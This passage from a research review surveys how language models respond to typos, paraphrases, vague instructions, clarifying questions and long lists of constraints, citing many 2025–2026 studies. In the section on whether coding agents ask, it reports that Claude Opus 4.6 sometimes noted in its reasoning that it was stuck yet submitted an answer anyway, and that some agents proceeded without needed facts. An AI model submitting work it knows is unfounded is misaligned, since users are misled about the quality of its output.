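| Word-level | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added context | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Each figure is for the most harmful change of its type, so a typical change lowers scores less. Stray spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and typos lowered it by 4.3, but spaces around punctuation lowered it by only 0.2. The settings were also more severe than most people's typing. Every word had a 50% chance of a typo, and about one character in ten had up to ten spaces after it.

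Paraphrases did far less harm than typos to every model except GPT-5. All six open-weight models lost at most 1.2 points when prompts were paraphrased. This agrees with the results of Hua and colleagues, whose templates were also clean rewordings by GPT-4o. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from how they altered the prompts. Romanou and colleagues caution that a language model may make a question clearer and easier when it paraphrases it, so people's own rewordings could be more disruptive.

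GPT-5's loss of 5.7 points is harder to interpret. The 95% confidence interval, which reflects differences between the benchmarks, runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so the result may not apply to the model as most people used it.

A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The comparison excluded the commercial models. Swapping two adjacent models counts as a new ranking but would leave the rank correlation at 0.94. Without worked examples, the measured correlations ranged from 0.91 for spaces around punctuation to 0.63 for line breaks at each end, so some changes reordered the models considerably.

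In tests by Romanou and colleagues, changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in correctness for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares, called brittleness scores, also include run-to-run variation because the researchers ran each prompt only once.

### How much of the Brittlebench loss is scoring

Brittlebench also has the kind of scoring problem that Hua and colleagues described. The prompt told models to put the letter of their answer inside a tag, and the software read only that letter. With quotation marks around the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.9% without worked examples and 10.7% with them. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so a result as low as 10.7% suggests that the software often found no letter to read.

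A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 left out the answers that the software could not read. Typos, missing function words and stray spaces then lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points, from 92.0% to 89.2%. In the main results, the same three changes lowered it by 5.1 points on average. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the separate analysis pooled all questions while the main one gave each benchmark equal weight. Still, a smaller loss would be expected if some of the loss in the main results came from the form of the answers. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the loss only slightly, to 2.4 points.

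In programming tasks, when word-level changes split words in the prompt, models copied the splits into their code and wrote lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The logic was right, but the programs could not run, so it was correct to score them as failures. Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval fell from 37% to 1%.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that typos interfere with answering itself. The study changed one character in only a tenth of the words. Averaged over four benchmarks, typos from hitting a neighbouring key lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5%, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning set to high. Filler such as "um" and "you know" had almost no effect on the open models tested.

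They attribute the different effects of misspellings and filler to tokenization. A familiar word is often a single token, but a misspelling can break it into fragments that were rare in the training data. Filler makes the prompt longer but leaves the other tokens intact.

Zhu and colleagues put typos either in the part of a maths problem needed for the answer or in an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Typos in the needed part lowered the scores of four open models by 21 points, compared with 2.5 points for typos in the irrelevant sentence. If typos mainly disturbed the format of the answer, their position should matter much less.

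Some of these typos changed the question. Swapping two digits turns 48 into 84, and no model can recover the original number. When a typo hit a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when typos hit only words. The overall losses on maths problems therefore exaggerate the models' sensitivity, but altered numbers cannot explain the 33%. Brittlebench avoids this problem by leaving mathematical expressions unchanged.

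### Whether model judges are sensitive too

If researchers replace rigid scoring with a model judge, the judge's own prompt becomes a possible source of error. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items with pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". They also repeated each instruction unchanged, which makes it possible to subtract the judge's ordinary inconsistency:

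cost of rewording = agreement between repeats − agreement between wordings

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the same verdict on factual statements 100% of the time when the instruction was repeated and 95.6% of the time when it was reworded, a cost of 4.4 points. The averages across judges were:

| Judge's task | Cost of rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
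| Decide whether a statement is correct | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues had set 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. After they allowed for the similarity of models from the same company, only the losses for coherence and factual correctness clearly exceeded that threshold. Their sample had no OpenAI judges, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions meant the same thing.

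Much of the loss for coherence came from the five-point scale, which gives a judge's ratings more room to vary. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points. For steady verdicts, a yes-or-no question is therefore a better choice than a rating where the task allows it.

Models that judge robot behaviour show the same weakness. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), models rated a robot's progress towards a goal from 1 to 5, with about nine paraphrases of the goal for each recording. GPT-5.1 gave the same recording both a failing and a passing score in 15% of cases when the paraphrases only replaced words, and in 30% when they turned a description of an action into a description of the desired result, or the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 5% and 16% of cases.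 A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained specifically to score robots, did better than both, at 3% and 9%.

None of this overturns the findings of Hua and colleagues. Their judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it, which is easier than any of the four tasks in JudgeSense. It also used the same instruction for every template within a benchmark. The phrasing of that instruction could make all twelve scores too high or too low, but it would do little to create or hide differences between them. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o mini as the judge barely changed the results on ARC-Challenge.

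### Training models to be less sensitive

If some sensitivity lies in the model, training should be able to reduce it. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) fine-tuned four small base models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B) on 48 datasets, each with several human-written templates. Sadrieh then tested them on 11 other datasets, whose tasks and templates were not in the training data.

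During training, each example produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would improve the model's answer. Different wordings of the same example often produce gradients that would move a weight in opposite directions. In Llama 3.2 1B, this happened for 57% of the weights, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

Sadrieh's method discards the smallest changes, finds the dominant direction for each weight, and averages only the gradients that agree with it. In the two smallest models, the method roughly halved the variation between wordings of the same question, though it slightly reduced accuracy in one of them. It did not give the same advantage in the 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights to save computing power.

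Accuracy under the worst template barely improved, even in the small models. On average, 54% of the variability came from templates that suited some questions and not others. The method reduces this variability but does little about a template that is bad for every question. Simply shuffling all the wordings into the training data gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, but did not make answers to individual questions much more consistent.

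Sadrieh's results also complicate the case against log-likelihood scoring, because the gap between the best and worst templates was smaller with log-likelihoods than with the models' written answers. Hua and colleagues found the opposite. Log-likelihood scoring can hide sensitivity because the correct option only has to score slightly higher than the others, whatever the model would write. But Sadrieh graded the written answers by word overlap with a reference answer, which can penalise a correct answer in an unexpected form. Sadrieh checked answers manually and found that the models did use the right format, so the grading method probably explains only part of the difference.

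### What is settled

Rigid scoring can produce very large false swings, so any study that relied on it, including the one that reported a 76-point spread in 2023, needs rescoring before its spreads count as evidence about models. Hua and colleagues did not regrade the 2023 outputs, so their work does not show how much of that spread was real. With tolerant scoring, clean rewordings usually change the average accuracy of instruction-tuned models by a point or two at most. The main exception is GPT-5 at minimal reasoning.

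Some sensitivity also clearly comes from the models. Their answers to individual hard questions change with the wording even when people do the grading, and typos in the important part of a question cause real errors.

The size of the remaining effect in the strongest current models is still unknown. The newest model these studies tested was GPT-5.4, which is older than GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. Measuring the effect properly would require running each wording several times and using a scorer that accepts a correct answer in any form. Hua and colleagues used such a scorer but did not repeat their runs, and Romanou and colleagues did neither for their main results.

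## What a model does with a vague instruction

Rewordings and most typos leave the task itself unchanged, whereas a vague instruction leaves part of it open.

*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory instructions. The examples below come from database questions in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026).

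| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | The words have more than one reading | Select "countries in the Middle East", when people draw the region's borders differently |
| Incomplete | Something the answer depends on is missing | Count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, with no time limit for "quick" |
| Contradictory | Nothing can satisfy every demand | Report on northern California schools, followed by the names of southern ones |

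Given a vague instruction, a model can commit to one reading, vary between readings from run to run, cover several readings in one output, or ask for clarification. Without the rule for broken goods, a model that commits labels the kettle message "fault" every time, and one that varies sometimes labels it "billing". A model that covers both readings gives each label with the condition under which it applies, and one that asks would ask which team refunds broken items.

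It takes repeated runs to tell whether a model interprets a vague instruction the same way each time or in different ways. Several tools for programmers rely on such runs. ClarifyGPT, from 2024, has a model write several programs for the same request and asks the user a question only if the programs behave differently. This works only if vague requests lead the model to write programs that behave differently.

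### Ten matching programs

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested that assumption on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B. They mainly used 378 tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. They used each task in an ambiguous, an incomplete and a contradictory version, which Larbi and colleagues had produced with GPT-4 and checked by hand.

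Two programs can look different and do the same thing, so Richter and Papadakis compared behaviour instead of text. They ran the programs on the benchmark's test inputs and put two programs in the same cluster only if their outputs matched on every input. They counted a task as a "semantic collapse" if all ten of its programs fell into one cluster.

They also measured inconsistency, the probability that two of the sampled programs give different outputs on a random test input. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, underspecified tasks raised it by a factor of 2.79 on average, as the designers of ClarifyGPT would expect. Yet on between 50.3% and 73.0% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, all ten programs were indistinguishable:

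| Version of the task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 59.8% | 50.3% | 73.0% |
| Incomplete | 66.1% | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| Contradictory | 64.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |

With 25 programs per task, the range was 23.8% to 61.6%.

Collapse does no harm when the model settles on the intended reading, but GPT-4.1-mini often didn't. Its ten programs matched and all failed the tests on 23.0% of the ambiguous tasks, 32.3% of the incomplete ones and 49.7% of the contradictory ones. Dividing these shares by those in the table gives the error rate when all ten programs agreed, which was 46%, 58% and 87% respectively.

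"Wrong" here means different from what the original, clear task asked for. A contradictory rewrite may make it impossible to tell what that was, so the 87% partly reflects the test's design. The rewrites are also artificial, though reviewers judged 85% of them natural before the researchers corrected the rest. But collapse onto a wrong program also occurred on about 11% of the original MBPP tasks.

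The task is to write a function that returns the maximum value in a mixed list, which can contain whole numbers, decimals and text. If the list contains 4, 7.5 and "pear", the maximum could be 4 (the largest whole number), 7.5 (the largest number of any kind) or "pear" (if the program compares everything as text). In every trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a function that returns the largest number of any kind. Under the benchmark's tests, the correct answer is the largest whole number. Many programmers would probably have done the same as Claude, and a more capable model might do so even more consistently. Because the trials all agree, a tool that checks for disagreement delivers the program without asking a question.

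### Why agreement is not understanding

Matching programs, like matching labels for the kettle message, cannot show which reading the writer had in mind. They are even a weak guide to how the model spreads its probability over the possible readings. If a model picks its favourite reading with probability 0.95, ten samples will all follow that reading 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To be confident that no other reading has a probability above ε, a tester needs

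k = ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε)

matching samples, where δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. With δ at 5%, ten matching samples rule out only alternatives with a probability above 26%. Ruling out anything above 1% takes about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $1.30 for one sample each. And after 300 matching programs for the mixed list, the tester would still not know that the tests wanted a whole number.

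Disagreement among a model's outputs is still a useful warning. Richter and Papadakis simulated ClarifyGPT's procedure with GPT-4.1-mini, and a language model with access to the intended program played the user. On ambiguous MBPP tasks, accuracy rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% on the original descriptions. On contradictory tasks, it rose only from 11.2% to 13.8%.

The questions were part of the problem because the procedure builds them from differences between the model's own programs. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the procedure asks the user about empty lists, and the answer makes the programs agree but leaves them wrong. The share of ambiguous tasks with matching but wrong programs grew from 23.0% before any questions to 48.7% after the last one.

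Accuracy fell much less on two other benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, vagueness lowered single-run accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. The problem descriptions include sample inputs and outputs, which supply some of what the wording leaves out.

### The same task, whole or in pieces

People often start with a vague request and add the details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do as well this way as when they get all the details at once.

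"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" splits 600 complete instructions into pieces. One is a maths problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, which leaves 12, so the answer is five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay needs to get ready, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours.

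Fifteen models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted each task ten times in each of three forms. The first form was the original instruction, the second listed all the pieces of that instruction in one message, and the third had a simulated user send one piece per message. The tasks involved code, database queries, function calls, maths, table captions and summaries.

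When the pieces were presented together as a list, models scored 95% as well on average as with the original instruction, so splitting the text had lost little information. With one piece per message, scores fell by an average of 39%. They fell about as much for the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 as for the others. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into only two messages lowered scores.

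Laban and colleagues separate what a model can do from how dependably it does it. For the ten scores on each instruction, on a scale from 0 to 100,

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, so the researchers conclude that models mostly lose reliability, not ability. These measures are coarse for the four task types scored only as right or wrong. A model that solves an instruction in two to eight of ten runs gets 100 for both aptitude and unreliability. If it went from always right to right three times in ten, its aptitude would not change. The two measures do show that models could often still solve a task given in pieces, but the average score is a better guide to how often.

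Laban and colleagues favour the explanation that models answer too early. The models fill gaps in the instruction with guesses, present a full solution, and then build on it when the user supplies the real details. The guesses remain part of the text from which the model computes every later reply.

When the user restated every piece of the instruction in a final message, GPT-4o's score on four of the task types rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when given the same pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation. Both versions ended with all the information in one message, so the 14-point gap must come from the earlier conversation. This favours collecting the requirements and starting a new conversation over correcting a long one.

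Lowering the temperature did not solve the problem either. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 when it received the whole instruction at once, but stayed around 30 when the instruction came in pieces.

The simulated user was unusually cooperative, since it never changed its requirements and eventually supplied all the information. The conversation also ended as soon as the model answered correctly, which gave the model several attempts at a task it otherwise had to solve in one. Both choices should make the measured loss too small. However, the simulated user revealed exactly one fact per message, which few people do, and this could make the measured loss too large.

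Newer models have improved somewhat. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026), an independent retest, measured the loss in points out of 100, not as a percentage of the original score. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 16.4, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. The much older GPT-4o lost 19.3.

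In the retest, the researchers also replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by 22.3 points on function calls but fell by 13.3 on code, perhaps because earlier replies to coding tasks contain usable drafts. The average gain was only 2.7 points, so early guesses cannot explain the whole loss, and deleting a model's replies is not a general remedy.

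### Whether models ask

A model could avoid many of these guesses by asking first. Trinh and colleagues tested whether coding agents ask when they should. These agents are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The researchers removed or muddled three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agents could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a missing fact if a question was about it and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The table shows the results on the database tasks, where success means solving the task in at least one of three attempts.

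| Model (April 2026) | Success with all facts given | Success when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the programming tasks, no model succeeded more than 10% of the time when it had to ask. The drops are this large partly because the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without help, whereas real requests often have gaps that a sensible guess can fill. But the low figures in the fourth column show that GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 carried on without most of the facts they needed, even though help was available. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

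Many of the gaps became visible only during the work. In the database task, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing facts when it could inspect the database and 11% when it could not. A model told to ask all its questions at the start would therefore miss many of the gaps.

To penalise both silence and pestering, Trinh and colleagues combine recall, the share of missing facts a model asks about, with precision, the share of its questions that are relevant:

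Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five missing facts by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in April, 57.5% on database tasks. Qwen3 32B learned to ask better questions through training that rewarded each relevant question and penalized each irrelevant one. Training on database tasks also helped on programming tasks, and vice versa. On a later ranking by Scale Labs, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. Both scores are higher than any April model's success rate or Ask-F1 when it had to ask for missing facts.

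### What questions gain and what they cost

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain from asking clarifying questions on 100 tasks based on freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client and then built the software alone. A task counted as solved only if the software passed every test.

| Model (October 2026) | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements from the start |
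|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking thus recovered 62% of the loss for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Stronger models did better after asking, with GPT-6 Astra at 67%, Claude Opus 5 at 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%. Every agent had instructions to clarify important details, so these results show how well models ask when told to, not whether they would ask unprompted. When the researchers quizzed the agents about requirements that the client had fully explained, the nine models still got between 2.8% and 6.4% of them wrong.

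A model's questions take up the user's time, and poor ones can also make the output worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that extra questions on software tasks add irrelevant or unusable information to the prompt, which offsets any benefit. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), people compared pairs of conversations. When both had the same number of questions, people found the one with less worthwhile questions more tiring 75% of the time, excluding ties. When the numbers differed, they found the conversation with more questions more tiring overall in only 62.5% of answers. Limiting the number of questions is therefore a crude way to make conversations less tiring.

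It is better to ask a question only when the answer would change the output. *CONTRA* (2026) applies this test to code by keeping only questions whose answers would make the program behave differently. With agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it balanced finding necessary questions against avoiding needless ones better than the methods it was compared with. ClarifyGPT's approach tended to produce many unnecessary questions. The shop's sorter should therefore ask about the refund rule, which determines where the kettle message goes, but not about the kettle's colour.

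Users like being asked clarifying questions, but this is not evidence that the questions improve the output. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered clarifying questions felt better understood and more satisfied, and reported less need to double-check the response. They rated its usefulness at 5.6, against 5.4 without questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Responses that broke a requirement scored only 0.35 points lower than correct ones, so users who don't double-check because the model asked good questions could easily miss an error.

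## When more detail in the instruction helps and when it hurts

Adding detail is the obvious way to fix a vague instruction, but different kinds of detail affect the model differently. The table shows four kinds that the appliance shop could add to its command.

| Kind of detail | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement on the output | If an item is broken, choose fault | Settles which outputs are correct |
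| Steps to follow | First check whether the parcel arrived, then whether the item works | Supplies part of the route to the answer |
| Context | The team that handles broken goods also arranges refunds | Supplies facts from which the model can infer the right label |
| More precise vocabulary | "Classify this complaint" instead of "Sort this message" | Narrows the meaning, and sometimes changes it |

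A more precise word can fit some inputs badly. In the vocabulary example, some of the shop's inputs are questions about gift cards, which are messages but not complaints.

### Stated and unstated requirements

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when prompts for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions leave out requirements. For each task, they collected 20 plausible requirements, partly from real prompts and partly by having GPT-4o look for likely failures. One travel requirement was to mention visa rules.

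Each test prompt stated ten of the twenty requirements, and the selection rotated so that every requirement appeared equally often. Scripts and a model judge then checked the outputs against all twenty. The judge agreed with a human checker 95.6% of the time.

Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often on average when the prompt omitted it. The effect varied enormously. The largest drop was 93.1 points, yet in 41.1% of cases the model met the unstated requirement in more than 98% of its outputs. How often it did so depended on the type of requirement:

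| Type of requirement | Share that models met without being told |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every input | 53.2% |
| Applies only to some inputs | 22.9% |

Models often open with a summary by default, but a rule about weather warnings applies only to some trips and is harder to guess. Developers seem to focus on requirements that models often meet anyway rather than on rules for particular cases. Of the requirements that came from existing prompts, models met 65.2% without being told, and only 14.3% were rules for particular cases.

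Whether a model meets an unstated requirement depends on its default behaviour, which can change with the next version. Yang and colleagues compared three releases of GPT-4o and three generations of Llama 3 70B. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May 2024 version to produce outputs that were easy to skim.

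Reading a few outputs is a poor way to find such gaps. If a rule applies to one input in five and the model breaks it half the time, a developer has to read 29 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

Stating every requirement in the prompt can also make outputs less reliable. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some requirements conflicted. In 11.4% of pairs, stating one lowered compliance with the other by more than 5%, as when code explanations had to suit beginners and also describe error handling. Compliance with other requirements fell without any obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

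Despite this drop, stating 19 requirements worked better on average than stating only half of the twenty would. In two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, models met 83.6% of stated requirements and 59.5% of unstated ones. At those rates, outputs from a prompt that states ten of its twenty requirements would meet about 72% of the twenty. With 19 stated, compliance was 78.5%.

### How failures add up

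An average of 85% may sound tolerable, but a usable output often has to meet every requirement at once. If a model meets each of k requirements with probability p, and failures are independent,

probability of meeting all k = pᵏ

With 20 requirements and 95% compliance on each, this gives 0.95²⁰ = 0.358. Only about 36% of outputs meet all of them.

| Compliance with each requirement | Meets all 5 | Meets all 10 | Meets all 20 |
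|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that failures on different requirements are independent. If the same 5% of outputs failed every requirement, the other 95% would be perfect, but if no output failed more than one requirement, none would be perfect.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested whether failures on different constraints tend to occur together. Fifteen models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs, and a program checked the results. The average correlation between failures on two constraints was only 0.067, where 0 means no correlation.

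Compliance with each constraint also fell as the list grew. Averaged over the models, it followed

p(k) = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

so every added constraint lowered the success rate on each one by about 8%. With eight constraints, models met 41% of them individually but met all eight in only 5.7% of outputs. GPT-5.5 did best, and even its rate of fully compliant outputs fell below 50% at seven constraints. For Claude Opus 4.7 this happened at six, and for 12 of the 15 models at three or fewer.

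Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures were not independent. It met 42.1% of constraints overall and all of them in 39.4% of outputs, so its failures mostly occurred together. More than half the time, it left out the tags around its answer. Its reasoning then ended up in the text that the program checked, which could break many constraints at once.

Sometimes instructions conflict with each other. In an example from *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and followed the one to answer in JSON, a data format for software. It then could not follow four others, which depended on Markdown formatting or letter case. The output did not show that there was a conflict. A better model would not have helped, but someone reading the list could have spotted the problem.

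### How many instructions are too many

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models much simpler instructions, and many more of them. Each model had to write a business report that included every word on a list, which ranged from 10 to 500 words. With 500 words on the list, the best model included 68% of them.

Compliance declined in three ways as the number of required words grew. Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed almost perfect up to 150 or more words and then got worse. GPT-4.1 declined steadily from the start. Llama 4 Scout dropped steeply and levelled off at a low rate. When many words were required, models mostly left words out instead of using a variant such as "accountable" for "accountability".

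Newer models do much better on this test. In May 2026, Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated it in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Arize first reproduced the old results to within about 10 points on three of the original models. Current models scored 100% at 500 words, so Arize extended the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to drop words at around 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words on a 5,000-word list. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip.

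GPT-5.5 could handle thousands of keywords but usually failed to meet seven of Vasileva's constraints together, probably because the instructions were of different kinds. Adding one keyword doesn't remove another, but adding a sentence to fit in a required word changes the sentence and word counts and may introduce a forbidden letter. Vasileva found that compliance fell twice as fast for constraints on structure as for constraints on words. Arize's result is good evidence that a model can keep track of a very long list, but weak evidence that it can follow 2,000 business rules.

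A limit on the number of instructions applies only to a given model and kind of instruction. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured one precisely for GPT-4o mini by having it replace certain words with others in a meaningless text. The model could apply 37 or 38 replacement rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing.

Measured compliance also depends on how researchers check it. Kutomanov, Harada and colleagues (2025) found in *When Instructions Multiply* that a model judge passed 66% of outputs with ten instructions, while a program passed 21%. A program is therefore the better check for a requirement such as an exact sentence count.

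Too many constraints in a prompt seem to damage compliance more than the substance of the answer. On science problems in *SciIF* (2026), compliance fell steeply as constraints accumulated, while correctness stayed comparatively stable. One exception is a 2026 experiment by Mittal, cited by Kutomanov, in which a formatting requirement cut one model's accuracy on school maths problems from 93% to 27%.

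Putting the most important requirements first does not reliably help. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models neglected later instructions more, especially when given 150 to 200 instructions. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), most models also followed early constraints better, but Claude and Gemini models did better on later ones. Vasileva found that position had almost no effect. In Vasileva's tests, having the model plan before writing did not help, and letting it correct itself or make five attempts raised the limit by only one or two constraints. Repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt looks more promising, since it often brought compliance back to between 90% and 100% in Mittal's experiments.

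### Choosing which requirements to state

Since models meet many requirements by default and long lists lower compliance, a prompt could state only the requirements the model would otherwise miss. Yang and colleagues built an optimizer to find them. Including or leaving out each of twenty requirements allows about a million combinations, so the optimizer tries only a few. It scores the outputs against all the requirements, including those left out of the prompt, and uses the results to choose the next combination.

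They compared this with a second optimizer, which uses the same scores to rewrite the prompt. It groups related requirements, merges some and occasionally drops one. Both optimizers started from prompts with 19 requirements for Llama 3.3 70B and could try nine prompts. The table shows average compliance.

| Task | Original prompt | Selected requirements | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code explanation | 75.4% | 77.3% | 84.2% |
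| Travel advice | 80.3% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| Product descriptions | 83.5% | 92.2% | 91.3% |

Selecting requirements gained 3.8 points on average and rewriting gained 5.8. The 4.8% improvement in the paper's summary is the average of these two gains. Most of the gain from selection came from product descriptions, perhaps because some requirements on that list conflicted, such as making the text easy to skim and not using Markdown.

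Selection also shortened the prompts by 41 to 45%, because the optimizer dropped more than half of the requirements. The shorter prompts did at least as well, so much of a long prompt can be redundant. But whether the model meets the dropped requirements then depends on its defaults, which tend to change with updates. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the full list outside the prompt and testing every requirement on it whenever the model changes.

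The optimizer tests used only Llama 3.3 70B and, for a web programming task, Qwen3 30B. Leaving out requirements may help less with models that can follow more of them at once.

### Steps, context and missing information

Steps and context, unlike requirements, help the model reach the right answer without changing what that answer is. In *DETAIL Matters*, Kim (2025) tried to measure the value of such detail with 30 reasoning tasks written by GPT-4. GPT-4 then rewrote each detailed prompt into a moderate and a vague version. It was told to keep the core question but "remove guidance and constraints". This cut the average prompt from 124 tokens to 57.

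| Model and method | Vague | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| GPT-4, told to reason step by step | 72% | 81% | 90% |
| GPT-4, majority of five answers | 75% | 84% | 91% |
| o3-mini, plain prompt | 34% | 51% | 68% |
| o3-mini, told to reason step by step | 45% | 62% | 78% |
| o3-mini, majority of five answers | 50% | 66% | 81% |

Accuracy was higher with more detailed prompts for every type of task. The gain from vague to detailed prompts was 47 points for maths problems, 36 for logic puzzles and 29 for questions about code, but only 8 for common sense and 2 for decision-making.

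The added detail may have produced these gains by making the question clearer or by giving away part of the solution. The vague version may also have lost a fact that the answer depends on. In the problem about Jay's snowballs, for example, leaving out the melting changes the correct answer. A hint to subtract the melting from the hourly rate would give away most of the solution.

Missing information probably explains a large part of the loss from vague prompts, since reasoning cannot recover a deleted number. Kim's figures offer a rough test. If detailed prompts helped mainly by supplying steps, telling the model to work out its own steps should close much of the gap between vague and detailed prompts. That instruction only reduced the gap from 23 points to 18 for GPT-4 and from 34 to 33 for o3-mini. The pattern across tasks also fits the missing-information explanation, because maths and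 logic problems usually depend on every stated condition.

The detailed prompts contained guidance by design, so they may still have improved results by giving away steps. Nobody checked by hand whether the vague versions still had the same answers, and GPT-3.5 did the grading without validation. With 30 tasks, each task is worth 3.3 points. The low scores of o3-mini are also odd, because it is a reasoning model that normally does better than GPT-4 at maths, not a variant of GPT-3.5 Turbo as Kim describes it. Kim advises reading the results as directional only.

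The study therefore supports including every fact that the answer depends on. This agrees with the finding that coding agents did badly when researchers withheld such facts. The study does not show that spelling out the steps helps. A test of that would keep all the facts in both prompts and remove only the guidance from one. For the shop, telling the model which team arranges refunds is the safer addition, because the model could not work that out by reasoning.

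### More precise words

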